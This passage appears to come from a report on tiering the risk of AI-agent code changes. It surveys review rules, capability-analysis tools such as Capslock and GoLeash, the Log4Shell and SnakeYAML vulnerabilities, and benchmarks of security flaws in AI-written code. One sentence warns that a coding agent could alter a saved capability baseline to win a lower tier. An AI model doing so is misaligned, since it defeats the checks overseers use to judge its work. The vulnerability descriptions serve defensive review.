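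The approximation fails when a change has many moderately risky parts. Three hundred report queries at $200 each would have a higher expected loss than the role file. *Assay* partly accounts for this by considering how many modules a change reaches as well as the highest risk score among them. Two moderate powers can also combine into a severe one, for instance when code that reads private records is also allowed to email outsiders. A team should list what the parts can do together before taking the highest rating.

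The US government has used a similar rule for whole computer systems since 2004. Under NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, agencies separately rate the potential harm from disclosure, improper alteration and loss of access as low, moderate or high for each type of information. For each kind of harm, the system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. If contract records rate moderate for disclosure and routine office records rate low, a system with both types of record gets a moderate rating for disclosure.

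Under the standard, password files and information about encryption keys also need protection that suits the most sensitive user data on the system. By the same reasoning, an access-role file should take the rating of the most sensitive thing it gives access to.

### Rating the assistant instead

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, also lets one high score decide the tier, but it rates the AI system rather than the code. A team scores the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Five concern its power to act: how independently it works, how far its decisions extend, what it may do, how many systems it reaches and whether it controls other agents. Three concern possible damage: how widely harm could spread, whether people could reverse it and whether one action could trigger a chain of others. The remaining four cover what the system remembers, how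 sensitive its data is, what it could infer by combining separate facts and how data could leave it.

A system is low risk only if it scores 1 on everything. A single score of 3 or full autonomy puts it in the top tier.

In the framework's worked example, an autocomplete tool scores 2 for remembering context during a session, 2 because it may see confidential source code, and 1 on each of the other ten dimensions. Its average is 1.17, which puts it in the medium tier. Another part of the framework conflicts with this scoring rule by giving low as the expected tier for such tools. The rating is the same whether a programmer uses the tool to write a page style or an access-role file, because neither 2 depends on what the code will do. A separate checklist covers writing infrastructure files and configuring deployment pipelines, but the answers aren't used in the calculation.

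This kind of rating can help a company decide whether to allow a tool and what data to show it, but not which of the tool's changes need the most evidence. The rating also uses the tool's autonomy as an input, whereas the proposal uses the tier to decide how much autonomy to allow. Under ARC, a company could lower an assistant's tier by making it ask permission more often, even though the finished software would be just as powerful.

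The rule that one high score is enough is better justified. The framework paper argues that harmless properties should not cancel out a dangerous one. For example, an illustrative decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes into the top tier because it handles regulated data. The paper acknowledges that the rule could discourage useful products, and mentions voice technology that was introduced in Britain's National Health Service despite its high-risk features. It responds that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards.

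A bigger problem is that a score of 3 on any one of the twelve dimensions puts a system in the top tier. If each dimension independently had a one in ten chance of a 3, about 72% of systems would end up there. Of the seven types of system in the examples, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low.

The highest-score rule needs a short list of items that could each cause severe harm alone. The six kinds of authority come close to meeting that condition, but the modifiers (reach, reversal and notice) don't. For example, a newsletter with a spelling mistake reaches every customer and can't be unsent, but it does little harm. The modifiers should therefore adjust the estimated loss rather than set the tier directly.

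### What published rules count as high

Several organisations rate individual changes. The IET recommends three levels and lists the kinds of change that should start at medium or high. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* calls for human approval, especially for "security-sensitive or high-blast-radius code" (a high blast radius means that a failure would do wide damage), but it has no scored tiers. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* is a design for rating every proposed change on four levels. Changes involving certain subjects get a minimum level, which a separate score can raise but not lower. At Vercel and Ona, AI systems apply company rules on which changes a person must review.

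| Rule | What it treats as high risk | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| IET | Payments, identity, permissions, data deletion, regulated data, infrastructure access, irreversible operations, poorly understood outside services (all medium or high) | None |
| AWS | Security-sensitive code, code with wide effects, novel logic | None stated |
| GitLab | Critical: payments, cryptography, secrets. High: login and permissions, database restructuring, infrastructure, personal data and audit records | No size limit |
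| Vercel | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | Always high at 100 or more files |
| Stark | Authentication and authorisation, database restructuring, infrastructure and pipelines, shared message formats, audit logs and monitoring | Needs a person at 1,000 or more lines |

The rules are most similar in how they treat access and infrastructure. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery*, a handbook chapter, lists login code, payments and data access as critical paths that require human sign-off, regardless of who wrote the code.

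GitLab's and Ona's rules differ more on payments. GitLab gives payments a higher minimum tier than login and permissions, while Ona's six criteria don't mention payments. A short refund function could therefore pass all six, although Ona's reviewing agent may still send it to a person. GitLab's order is also questionable, because someone who gains an administrator's access can often issue refunds as well as read private data. The minimum tier for code that controls access should be at least as high as the minimum for anything a person could do with that access.

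Companies disagree most clearly about how much the size of a change should matter. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company's review agent does not approve large changes, which are harder to understand and reverse. Rootly required small pull requests for two years, then dropped the rule. Its engineers found that splitting an agent's work scattered related decisions across several pages and made them harder to review. PagerDuty points out that one line in a billing system can carry more risk than a much larger documentation update.

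Both sides have a point. A longer change is more likely to contain a flaw that a reviewer misses, but its length doesn't determine how much harm the flaw could do. A size limit is therefore a sensible extra condition for letting an agent work alone, but a poor substitute for the tier. Similarly, the novel logic that concerns AWS is more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't necessarily hold more authority.

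Rootly's replacement also has a weakness, because its AI reviewer assesses a change by what users would see break if the change had a bug. That works for a bug that removes the checkout button, but not for one that lets support staff read every customer record, since they would see nothing break.

GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* ties autonomy to the condition of a whole codebase, including its tests, documentation and review practices, which is a different basis from the company's own rating design. A codebase's condition is relevant because good tests reduce the chance of a flaw, but it doesn't distinguish a login check from a help page in the same codebase. The playbook partly makes up for this with sample instructions that tell agents not to change the pipeline file or database restructuring scripts unless a person agrees.

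### Judgement and measured outcomes

Most of these rules are based on judgement. The IET and AWS give reasons for their categories but no results from using them. GitLab's ratings are only informational for now, and PagerDuty's system does not yet decide what to merge. *Assay* says only that its thresholds are "explicit, monotone in radius and risk, and cheap". Ona chose its criteria by watching for two weeks which changes reviewers approved without adding anything, but those changes were not necessarily safe.

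Vercel let 671 low-risk changes skip human review and later reverted none of them, compared with two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. This is good evidence that low-tier changes in that codebase can safely skip review. It doesn't show that the high tier contains the right changes, because Vercel never let high-tier changes skip review.

Meta is an exception to the reliance on judgement. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses who or what wrote a change, that source's track record, and a trained model's prediction of the risk. Changes that went through the system had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. A large gap is expected because the system selects changes that already look safe.

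Revert and incident counts also include only the failures that somebody noticed. A broken checkout button would show up within a day, but an access role that is too broad might never show up.

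## Finding out in advance what a change will be able to do

To assign a tier before code goes into real use, a team has to predict what the code will be able to do. Methods range from checking file names to having a language model read the codebase, and they can give very different answers for the same change.

### Six lines in a date helper

Suppose an online shop has a helper function that turns a date into text, such as "2026-12-05". Support staff want to see the time too, so an agent edits six lines and the helper now returns "2026-12-05 14:32".

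The shop's payment service imports the same helper and labels each charge with the order number and the formatted date. The payment provider ignores a second charge with the same label, which protects customers when a connection drops and the service resends its request. After the edit, a retry two minutes later carries a new label, and the customer pays twice.

The edit therefore has authority over money, although none of the six lines mentions it. Five methods could help a team find that out.

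| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| File paths and owners | Names of the changed files and a list of sensitive folders | A tier, or a team that must approve |
| Call graph | Source code of the program and its libraries | The system operations that each function can reach |
| Dependency graph | Each program's list of the packages it includes | The programs that will contain the changed code |
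| Deployment records | Settings of the running service | Its account, network access, secrets and data |
| Language model | The change, plus any code the model looks up | A description of the authority and a suggested tier |

### File paths and owners

The crudest method looks only at where the changed files are. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company uses paths and size to decide how many AI agents review a change. The rule has four steps:

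1. A change that touches a security-sensitive file, or more than 50 files, gets a full review by at least seven agents.
2. Any other change of up to 10 lines in up to 20 files is trivial and gets two agents.
3. A change of up to 100 lines in up to 20 files gets a "lite" review by four agents.
4. Everything else gets a full review.

The check for sensitive files comes first, so even a one-line edit in a folder named `auth/` or `crypto/` gets a full review. The rule is fast and easy for engineers to predict, but it over-rates some changes, such as a spelling correction in a comment inside `auth/`.

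In the month to 9 April 2026, about 60% of Cloudflare's reviews were full ones (78,611, compared with 27,558 lite and 24,529 trivial). The company does not report how many were full because the change touched a sensitive path and how many because of its size. Over-rating a change costs little, because a full review averaged $1.68 and a trivial one $0.20. The same rule would be much more expensive if the top tier required an engineer to read the code.

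Ownership labels work similarly. Many codebases contain a file that assigns each folder to a team, and a change to that folder needs the team's approval. A shop could use these labels to send every change in its payments folder to the payments team.

The date helper would probably be in a folder such as `utils/`, owned by whoever maintains the shared tools. Under Cloudflare's rule, a six-line edit there counts as trivial. Paths show only the authority that somebody thought of when naming the folders.

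Cloudflare also removes lock files from what its AI reviewers see. These long, automatically generated files record the exact version of every library a program includes. Leaving them out spares the reviewers a lot of irrelevant text, but a change to a lock file is sometimes the only sign that a program will include different code.

Cloudflare gives no error rate for its path rule. *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of code reviews, offers a distant comparison. It reports that when researchers used keywords to find review comments about security, only 14% of the comments they found were relevant, and they missed 87% of the relevant ones. Path rules probably do better, because engineers choose folder names more deliberately than the words in a comment.

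### Call graphs and Capslock

A call graph maps a program, with a point for each function and an arrow from each function to the ones it calls. Programs normally open files and network connections through a limited set of functions in the language's standard library, so a tool can follow the arrows to find which of those functions a piece of code can reach, regardless of what its folder is called.

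Capslock, which Google (2023) released for the Go programming language, identifies what a package is able to do. Its developers labelled the sensitive standard library functions with capabilities, such as using files, using the network or starting another program. Capslock traces every chain of calls from a package, through the libraries it includes, to a labelled function. Google suggests comparing the result with the package's purpose. A data analysis package, for example, should not need the network.

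Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* shows a project that can start other programs because one of its libraries sometimes runs the version-control tool Git, a reasonable use. It also shows malicious code from a 2022 attack, in which one small start-up function could access files and the network, run commands and modify system settings.

A team rating a pull request mostly needs to know what has changed. Google's *capslock* (2025) can list the capabilities added between two versions of a codebase. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), which builds on *capslock*, stops the automated build when the code or its libraries gain a capability missing from a saved baseline. If the agent had made the date helper download a table of time zones, both tools should have flagged the new network access.

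They would report nothing for the edit the agent actually made. That is correct but incomplete. Formatting a date needs no system operation before or after the edit, but the helper's authority comes from what the payment service does with the text the helper returns. An engineer could follow the arrows backwards from the helper to the payment service, but would still have to notice that the text ends up in a charge label.

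Google's *Caveats* lists further limits. If a function reads a file only when a certain setting is true, Capslock assigns file access to every caller, including those that always set it to false. When code starts another program or uses a language feature that the analysis can't follow, Capslock usually reports that feature as a capability of its own, so the user knows about the gap. But it does not detect ordinary logic errors such as the double charge.

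In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) tested Capslock on five large Go projects. They inserted malicious code into each package that ran during their tests, one at a time, and checked whether the code added a capability that Capslock had not already found there. In Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, 441 packages ran. Capslock's graph left out 282 of them, typically because other code loaded them in ways Capslock couldn't trace. When the inserted code stole system information, Capslock caught it in 102 of the remaining 159 packages.

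Some of the misses happened because Capslock puts reading and writing files in the same category, so a package that already reads files can start writing them without triggering a new warning. This is a serious weakness in a tool for rating changes, because powerful code usually has broad capabilities already, and a dangerous edit may only change how the code uses them.

The researchers' own tool, GoLeash, records which system operations each package performs while the program runs its tests. It caught the same malicious code in all 159 packages. However, it can't observe code that the tests never run, and Capslock covered another 721 Kubernetes packages that the tests didn't reach. A team that can run both tools should do so, since they mostly miss different things.

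### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph shows which programs include a package, either directly or through other packages. It is the first of these methods that would link the date helper to payments without anyone reading code, because the payment service's list of packages includes the helper.

Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Package?*, looked up 45 widely used Java packages in a public index and found 37,192 other packages that depended on them. A company's private programs would not appear in such an index, so the people who maintain a popular package can't know everything their code will control. A company that uses the package can find out what it will control in the company's own programs.

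If the helper takes the highest tier of any program that includes it, the edit is correctly rated high-risk. But every other package in the payment service gets the same tier, including one that only picks colours for log messages. The graph shows which code a program includes, but not what the program uses it for.

Change impact analysis tries to predict which functions an edit will affect. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a system that lists everything connected to the edited code, then uses language models to remove irrelevant entries. The models made the lists more accurate, but even the best version missed many affected functions. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) found that showing the model the exact lines changed improved its predictions only slightly. A team could use these predictions to direct a reviewer's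 attention, but it would be risky to lower a change's tier because the payment service is missing from the list.

Dependency graphs also leave out programs that communicate over a network. If the shop ran the date helper as a separate service, the payment service would request formatted dates from it without importing any of its code. Cloudflare acknowledges a similar limit in its AI reviewers, which can flag a change to how programs communicate but can't verify that every receiving program has adapted.

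### Deployment records

Deployment records show which account a service uses, which machines it may contact, which secrets it holds and which data it can read. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for the power an AI agent gets from surroundings like these, and deployed code has it too.

According to the shop's records, the payment service has a key that can charge and refund customers, while the support screen has a read-only account and no key. The same six lines therefore have much more authority in the payment service than in the support screen, and the edit should get the higher of the two ratings.

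The helper gets more access than it needs because Go combines all of a program's packages into a single file. As Cesarano and colleagues explain, the operating system can't identify which package is making a request. Any code in the payment service, even code that only formats dates, can use the service's network access and could probably read its key.

Deployment records are the best basis for lowering a rating if something outside the program enforces the limits they describe. If a firewall lets the payment service contact only the payment provider, a hidden attempt to send data elsewhere will fail whatever the call graph shows. But these limits do not restrict what other programs do on the service's behalf. The payment provider, for example, will still move money whenever it receives a valid request. The records can also be hard to interpret, particularly when overlapping cloud access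 policies determine what an account may do.

A company can add tighter limits of its own with GoLeash, which can restrict each package in a running program to the operations it performed during testing. In the five projects, Cesarano and colleagues detected 98% of the attacks they inserted this way, compared with 32% when they applied one set of limits to the whole application. The restrictions increased the processor time for each request by 1.3% to 5.1%.

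Limits like these would remove most of the permissions the date helper inherits, but they would not prevent the double charge, because the edited helper still only formats text.

### Language models

A language model can take into account what code is for. If it can search the whole codebase, it might find the payment service, detect that the charge label includes the formatted date, and report that the edit affects money. It is unlikely to connect the edit to payments if it sees only the six changed lines.

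Companies already use models to make similar judgements. Adams and colleagues describe a component at Meta that compares each change with lists of safe and risky signals, and lets the change skip human review only if the component's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. That threshold makes the system cautious, but a confidence score is little evidence of accuracy unless somebody checks how often confident answers are right.

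The published accuracy figures are for related tasks:

- *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at the streaming service Prime Video that predicts which changes are risky to deploy. About 7% of the changes it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 21% of the risky ones. It measured specific features of each change and did better than language models that classified changes directly.
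- In the *SeRe* test, the older model GPT-4o found 77% of the comments about security, but 58% of the comments it picked out were about something else.
- Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested systems that use language models to dismiss false warnings from code analysis tools. With GPT-5.5, these systems wrongly dismissed between 27.5% and 45% of the confirmed bugs.

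None of these tests asked a model to identify the authority a change would have, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The last result is still a reason for caution because, as Li and colleagues point out, one example is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a reported bug means claiming that no possible run of the program could trigger it.

Ratings have the same asymmetry. A model can justify a high tier by finding one route from the helper to a payment, but a low tier is right only if no such route exists. Teams should therefore let a model raise a tier on its own, but let it lower one only with evidence that somebody can check. Li and colleagues' system follows a similar principle. A language model finds the relevant code and sets up a targeted analysis, then a conventional tool determines whether the error is possible.

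### Why no method is exact

No tool can perfectly predict what a program will be able to do. If a tool could always tell whether a program will ever move money, it could also tell whether any program will ever finish. Given a program that has nothing to do with money, a programmer could write a second one that runs the first to the end and then sends somebody a dollar. The second program would move money only if the first one finished, so the tool's answer about the second would also reveal whether the first finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

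A tool can still be right about many programs. When it can't work out the answer, its designers have to choose whether it reports too little or too much.

An analysis often reports too little when a program decides what to call while it is running. For example, the shop's payment service might read the name of its date formatter from a settings file. Someone could then switch formatters by editing that one word, without changing the source code or its call graph.

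Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, compared the call graphs from three Java tools with what programs did when they ran. They collected 1,459 calls that happened but were missing from the graphs, and the tools had given no warning of these gaps. The count is not a failure rate, because they studied only programs with at least one missing call. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports similar gaps for Android apps, caused partly by implicit calls that do not appear in the app's own code.

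Part of this problem can be fixed. Rafieian and colleagues used an AI agent to add warnings to the tools, and the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs the agent had not studied. A coding agent then rewrote programs to avoid the troublesome patterns, which fixed 30 of 47 missing calls without breaking the programs. A company could also require agents to write high-tier code in a style that its tools can analyse.

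The opposite choice is to include every call that might happen. As *NoCFG* (2021) points out, a graph that connects every function to every other never misses a call. But such a graph would also put every function in the top tier, because each one would appear able to reach the payment key.

Real tools are more selective, but indirect connections still add up quickly. deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* gives Capslock's results for a 2023 version of gRPC, a library that programs use to communicate with each other. Capslock found 9 direct routes to starting another program and 871 indirect ones. If that capability alone put software in a high tier, every Go service that included this version would be rated high-risk.

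Measured false-alarm rates vary with what a tool is used to find out. *NoCFG*'s tool for Python programs had a precision of about 90%, so test runs did not confirm about one in ten of the calls it predicted. Most of those unconfirmed calls turned out to be correct, so the true false-alarm rate was lower. The tool also missed 11% of the calls that did happen.

Rahman and colleagues rebuilt their Java call graphs with a more precise method, which removed 39% of the calls but only about 3% of the findings that a package could reach a particular sensitive operation. The more precise method also over-estimates, so the true error is larger, but a rough graph can evidently still produce a useful list of capabilities. The lists also varied considerably, since half of the 30,772 package versions they examined called no sensitive operations.

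Capability analysis therefore need not put everything in the top tier. The greater risk of that comes from the rule that shared code inherits the tier of the most powerful program that includes it, because nearly every program needs shared code for tasks like formatting dates. Changing the design may be easier than improving the estimate. If the payment service gave each order a random label and stored it for retries, the date helper would no longer affect whether a customer pays twice. The helper could then reasonably move to a lower tier, provided the permissions it inherits were also limited.

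### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In 2013 its developers accepted a request for a feature that let a log message contain an instruction to look up an object through JNDI, Java's system for finding objects by name. The object could be on another machine. The feature was on by default, and according to Rahman and colleagues, most developers didn't know Log4j had it.

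In 2021 the public learned that the feature let strangers take control of servers. An attacker had to get a server to log some text, which was often easy because many servers log what visitors type, such as a username in a failed login. If the text contained a lookup that pointed to the attacker's machine, Log4j fetched an object from there, and the server could then run the attacker's code with all the authority of the program writing the log. The flaw became known as Log4Shell and affected most organisations with a network.

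A path rule would probably have treated the original change as routine because it improved a logging library. A capability comparison could have flagged it. Rahman and colleagues' list of sensitive operations has a separate category for naming and directory lookups, and a new entry there would have looked strange in a logging library. But a tool with a single category for all network access might have shown nothing new, because logging libraries often send their records to another machine.

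Current versions of Log4j's core package still reach 10 or 11 of the 15 capabilities that Rahman and colleagues track, depending on the method of analysis, while the logging library Timber reaches none in its own code. The researchers caution that more capabilities do not necessarily mean more risk, but the comparison gives a team choosing a library reason to ask whether it needs the extra features.

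The most important fact was how many powerful programs included Log4j, and the dependency graph and deployment records would have shown it. A company could have rated its own code perfectly and still been exposed, because installing a version of Log4j with the lookup feature gave its servers a dangerous ability even if its engineers changed none of their own code.

### When to redo a rating

A rating applies to a particular version of the code, with particular libraries, inside particular programs and with particular permissions. A team should redo it when any of these changes:

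- Another program starts to include the code.
- The service gets a new permission, secret, network connection or kind of data.
- A library in the program gains a capability.
- Someone changes a setting that turns on a feature or selects different code.
- Someone weakens a safeguard that justified a lower tier.

For libraries, Cesarano and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever a major version comes out or the release notes mention new privileged operations. They cite research showing that smaller updates rarely change what software can do. That is a reasonable way to limit manual work when the library's developers are honest, but an attacker who takes over a library can hide malicious code in a minor update and leave it out of the notes. Comparing capabilities automatically at every update is safer. The baseline for that comparison should be saved where the coding agent can't edit it,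 because an agent could otherwise alter it to get a lower tier for its change.

When a program reuses old code, the line that imports the code is the change that adds authority. For example, if a payment service imports a date helper that has existed for years, the team should rate the helper again when it reviews the import.

Copied code is harder to track than imported code. If an engineer or an agent pastes a helper function into the payment service, the dependency graph won't connect the two copies, and a later fix to the original won't reach the duplicate. The team should treat the pasted lines as new payment code, even if someone has already approved the same lines elsewhere.

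## Flaws in AI-written login, cryptography and input-handling code

A tier reflects how much harm a flaw could do, but the evidence a change needs also depends on how likely a flaw is. Researchers have measured that likelihood most thoroughly for code that checks logins, encrypts data or handles input from strangers. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of GitHub Copilot's security-relevant suggestions vulnerable. The earliest figures like this one are out of date, because Copilot then completed snippets of code, while current agents build and test whole features.

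### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent test. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities, of which 115 were public and 35 came from Java code at the companies where the project's security experts worked. For each one, Wu, Ge and colleagues removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They did this three times, removing only the affected functions, then the affected files, then a larger part of the codebase, which produced 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

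The task descriptions don't mention security, because people who ask an agent for a feature often don't. After the agent finishes, one set of hidden tests checks that its code works, and another set attacks the running program. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the first set and failed the second, and that the repaired code passed both.

Six agents attempted every task once, at their highest reasoning settings and without internet access. Their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and withstood the attacks in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 produced secure working code most often. Kimi-K3 did so least often, even though its code worked most often, so a team that chose its agent by functional tests alone would have picked the worst of the six for security.

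The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12% of the scenarios, and no other agent did better. On 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six agents produced secure code, so a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes, but no agent did so on the other 252.

The results vary widely by type of weakness. These figures combine all six agents:

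| Weakness family | Typical mistake | Scenarios | Code works | Code works and resists attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading or writing outside the memory meant for some data | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Letting a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | Running a visitor's text as part of a command or query | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
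| Deserialisation | Turning untrusted data into live program objects | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | Letting users see or do things meant for others | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Accepting values the program can't safely handle | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Letting a visitor make the server fetch something it shouldn't | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Returning data the visitor shouldn't see | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

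One of the 144 attempts in the eight information exposure scenarios succeeded (0.7%), as did three of the 126 attempts at server-side request forgery (2.4%). With so few successes, the difference between the two rates means little, but both are far below the rate for memory safety.

### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues explain this order by what each defence requires. A small check in the code the agent is already writing can prevent many memory errors. In one task, agents had to restore part of libheif, an image library that can build one image from others. The code follows a list of references until it reaches an ordinary image. If a malicious file contained an empty list, the original code read memory it should not have. Five of the six agents handled the empty list safely without being asked. Programmers usually write such a loop so that it handles an empty list,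 whether or not they are thinking about attackers.

Preventing server-side request forgery often requires a decision that the existing code doesn't specify. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server, can load information about a model from an address that a user supplies. If the address begins with `file://`, the server reads its own disk. The agents had to write the function that fetches the address and follows any links to the real file. All six wrote functions that did this and then read whatever file they found. GPT-5.6-Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests, yet an attacker could use it to read the server's list of user accounts. The official fix adds one check to ensure that the file is inside the models folder.

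An agent can tell from the code that a list might be empty, but it can't always tell which files a stranger is allowed to read. The researchers conclude that agents make code secure "as a side effect of writing it well" rather than by working out how somebody might attack it after deployment.

An engineer given the same description might also have left out the folder check, so the benchmark partly measures how incomplete the descriptions are. This matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether an agent may work alone, because the server exposes its files either way. If the agents lacked skill, better models would fix the problem, but if they lacked a policy, somebody has to write one.

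AI-written code is weakest in areas that include access control and information exposure. These correspond to deciding access and reading secrets, two of the six kinds of authority used to assign tiers. Code with either kind of authority therefore has a high chance of containing a flaw, and that flaw could cause a large loss.

### A settings importer that passed its tests

In one task, an agent was thorough but still left a server open to attack. It had to rebuild a Java component that imports settings from an uploaded ZIP archive. The settings are in YAML, a text format for configuration files. The specification required each file to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" (a list of names and values) and let the agent choose the parser.

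SnakeYAML, the library that reads the files, has a dangerous default. When a YAML file contains a tag that names a Java class, the default parser creates an object of that class. Some classes run code as soon as an object is created, which can create a file or load code from another machine. An attacker can therefore use the settings import feature to upload the right tag and make the server do these things with its own permissions.

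Kimi-K3 read the specification and 11 other files, wrote 207 lines and compiled them. It then wrote its own tests and found that its code would report a damaged archive as a successful import of zero settings. It fixed this and extended its tests to 33 checks. The code passed all 33, as well as all 14 hidden functional tests.

All four security tests failed. The test files made the server create files on its disk and contact a machine that the testers controlled. Kimi-K3 had used the default parser, as had Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe option, which rejects tags like those in the test files, and passed every test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code didn't compile.

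Kimi-K3's 33 checks covered ordinary and damaged files but no malicious ones. A team that accepts an agent's own tests as evidence should therefore look at what they cover, because the number of tests indicates little about security.

### Reminders and specific instructions

Some agents write safer code when the prompt mentions security. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for code without plausible vulnerabilities. The joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, but only from 18.0% to 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of working code changed by about three points at most.

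Such a large gain from one sentence suggests that three of the agents could already write more secure code than they had been producing. Most of their code still failed, however. They secured about half of the tasks on memory safety, file handling and deserialisation, but their success rates remained among the lowest for server-side request forgery and for information exposure, where a general reminder doesn't specify which data to withhold.

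Other experiments found smaller gains. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of runs when the researchers asked only for working code, and in 87.9% when they also asked for security. Asking for security also lowered the share of working code from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the drop in working but insecure code was mostly offset by a rise in code that didn't work.

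More specific instructions work better. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) selected 27 tasks on which agents tended to make a known mistake. They tried several kinds of guidance, including principles published by OWASP, a web security foundation.

| Guidance given to the agent | Runs in which it wrote the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
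| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions on what this task's code must check | 6.9% |

The differences between the first four rows are too small to be reliable, but the last two are clear improvements. Writing the most effective kind requires already knowing the vulnerability. All the agents in this part of the study used the same model, Qwen3.6, which may be partly why the reminder had so little effect compared with the earlier experiment.

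Guo and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from their mistakes. When shown the failing security test, agents fixed the code 85.7% of the time. But in a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the first failure. Agents applied the lesson to similar tasks when the researchers asked them to write themselves a note, but no agent wrote one unprompted. A team therefore shouldn't assume an agent is less likely to introduce a flaw just because it corrected the last one.

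To make lessons last, the researchers built a library of principles that they revise after each failure and keep only if new tests show an improvement. On one set of unseen tasks, the library raised the share of working code that was secure from about 80% to at least 97%. This is encouraging for flaws with good tests, but someone has to write those tests first.

### Login pages and cryptography

Few researchers have tested complete login systems. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five AI coding set-ups to build a small website with registration and login pages. They inspected the code and attacked the running sites, and reported one result for each combination of set-up and prompt. The models, which included GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest.

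All five set-ups protected their database queries against injection without being told to. None of them locked an account after repeated wrong passwords, so an attacker could keep guessing. None logged users out after a period of inactivity, and only one defended against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command.

These results fit the pattern of code that includes local checks but lacks policies. Protecting a query takes a standard change to one line, while locking accounts requires choosing how many login attempts to allow and counting them across requests. One of the five set-ups added a lockout when asked for a "secure" system. Four added it when given a summary of the US government's authentication guidelines, and all five did when asked to compare their code with the guidelines and correct it.

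Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found better results for cryptography. The company, which sells security testing and so benefits from customers' worry about insecure code, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks in July 2026. The models passed 87% of tests on choosing a cryptographic algorithm and 83% on SQL injection, in which a visitor's text alters a database query. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run a script in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in the site's records.

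The average was 56%, compared with 55% in the company's first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The average for Java was only 30%. Models that specialise in code did no better than general ones.

Choosing a strong algorithm is only the first step in using cryptography correctly. The 23,760 programs examined in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) test AI models on Java's security functions, and the list of possible mistakes covers much more than the algorithm:

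- A constant or predictable key lets an attacker decrypt the data without breaking the algorithm.
- A short key can be found by trying the possibilities.
- A predictable salt (a value mixed into a password before scrambling it) lets an attacker prepare guesses in advance.
- Too few rounds of scrambling make each guess cheap.
- A careless certificate check can connect the program securely to the wrong server.

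*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that AI-written Rust code repeats errors familiar from human code, such as keys written into the program and weak random numbers, and sometimes calls functions that don't exist. A program can make any of these mistakes and still pass a test of algorithm choice. Calls to nonexistent functions, at least, tend to fail when someone compiles the code.

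In the test of login pages, four of the five set-ups stored passwords with a suitably slow method when nobody mentioned security. The fifth used a fast method, which makes stolen passwords easier to guess. Singh and colleagues also mark down most of the code for not generating a salt explicitly. This seems too harsh, because standard password functions usually add one automatically.

The two large benchmarks differ on which flaws are hardest to avoid. The models Veracode tested did well on SQL injection and badly on cross-site scripting. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the joint rate was 19.4% for SQL injection and 31.5% for cross-site scripting. One possible explanation is that agents know the standard defence for an ordinary query, as the login pages suggest, while real SQL injection flaws tend to survive in unusual queries where that defence doesn't fit. A single high score is not a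 good enough reason for a team to relax its checks on database code.

### Old flaws as templates

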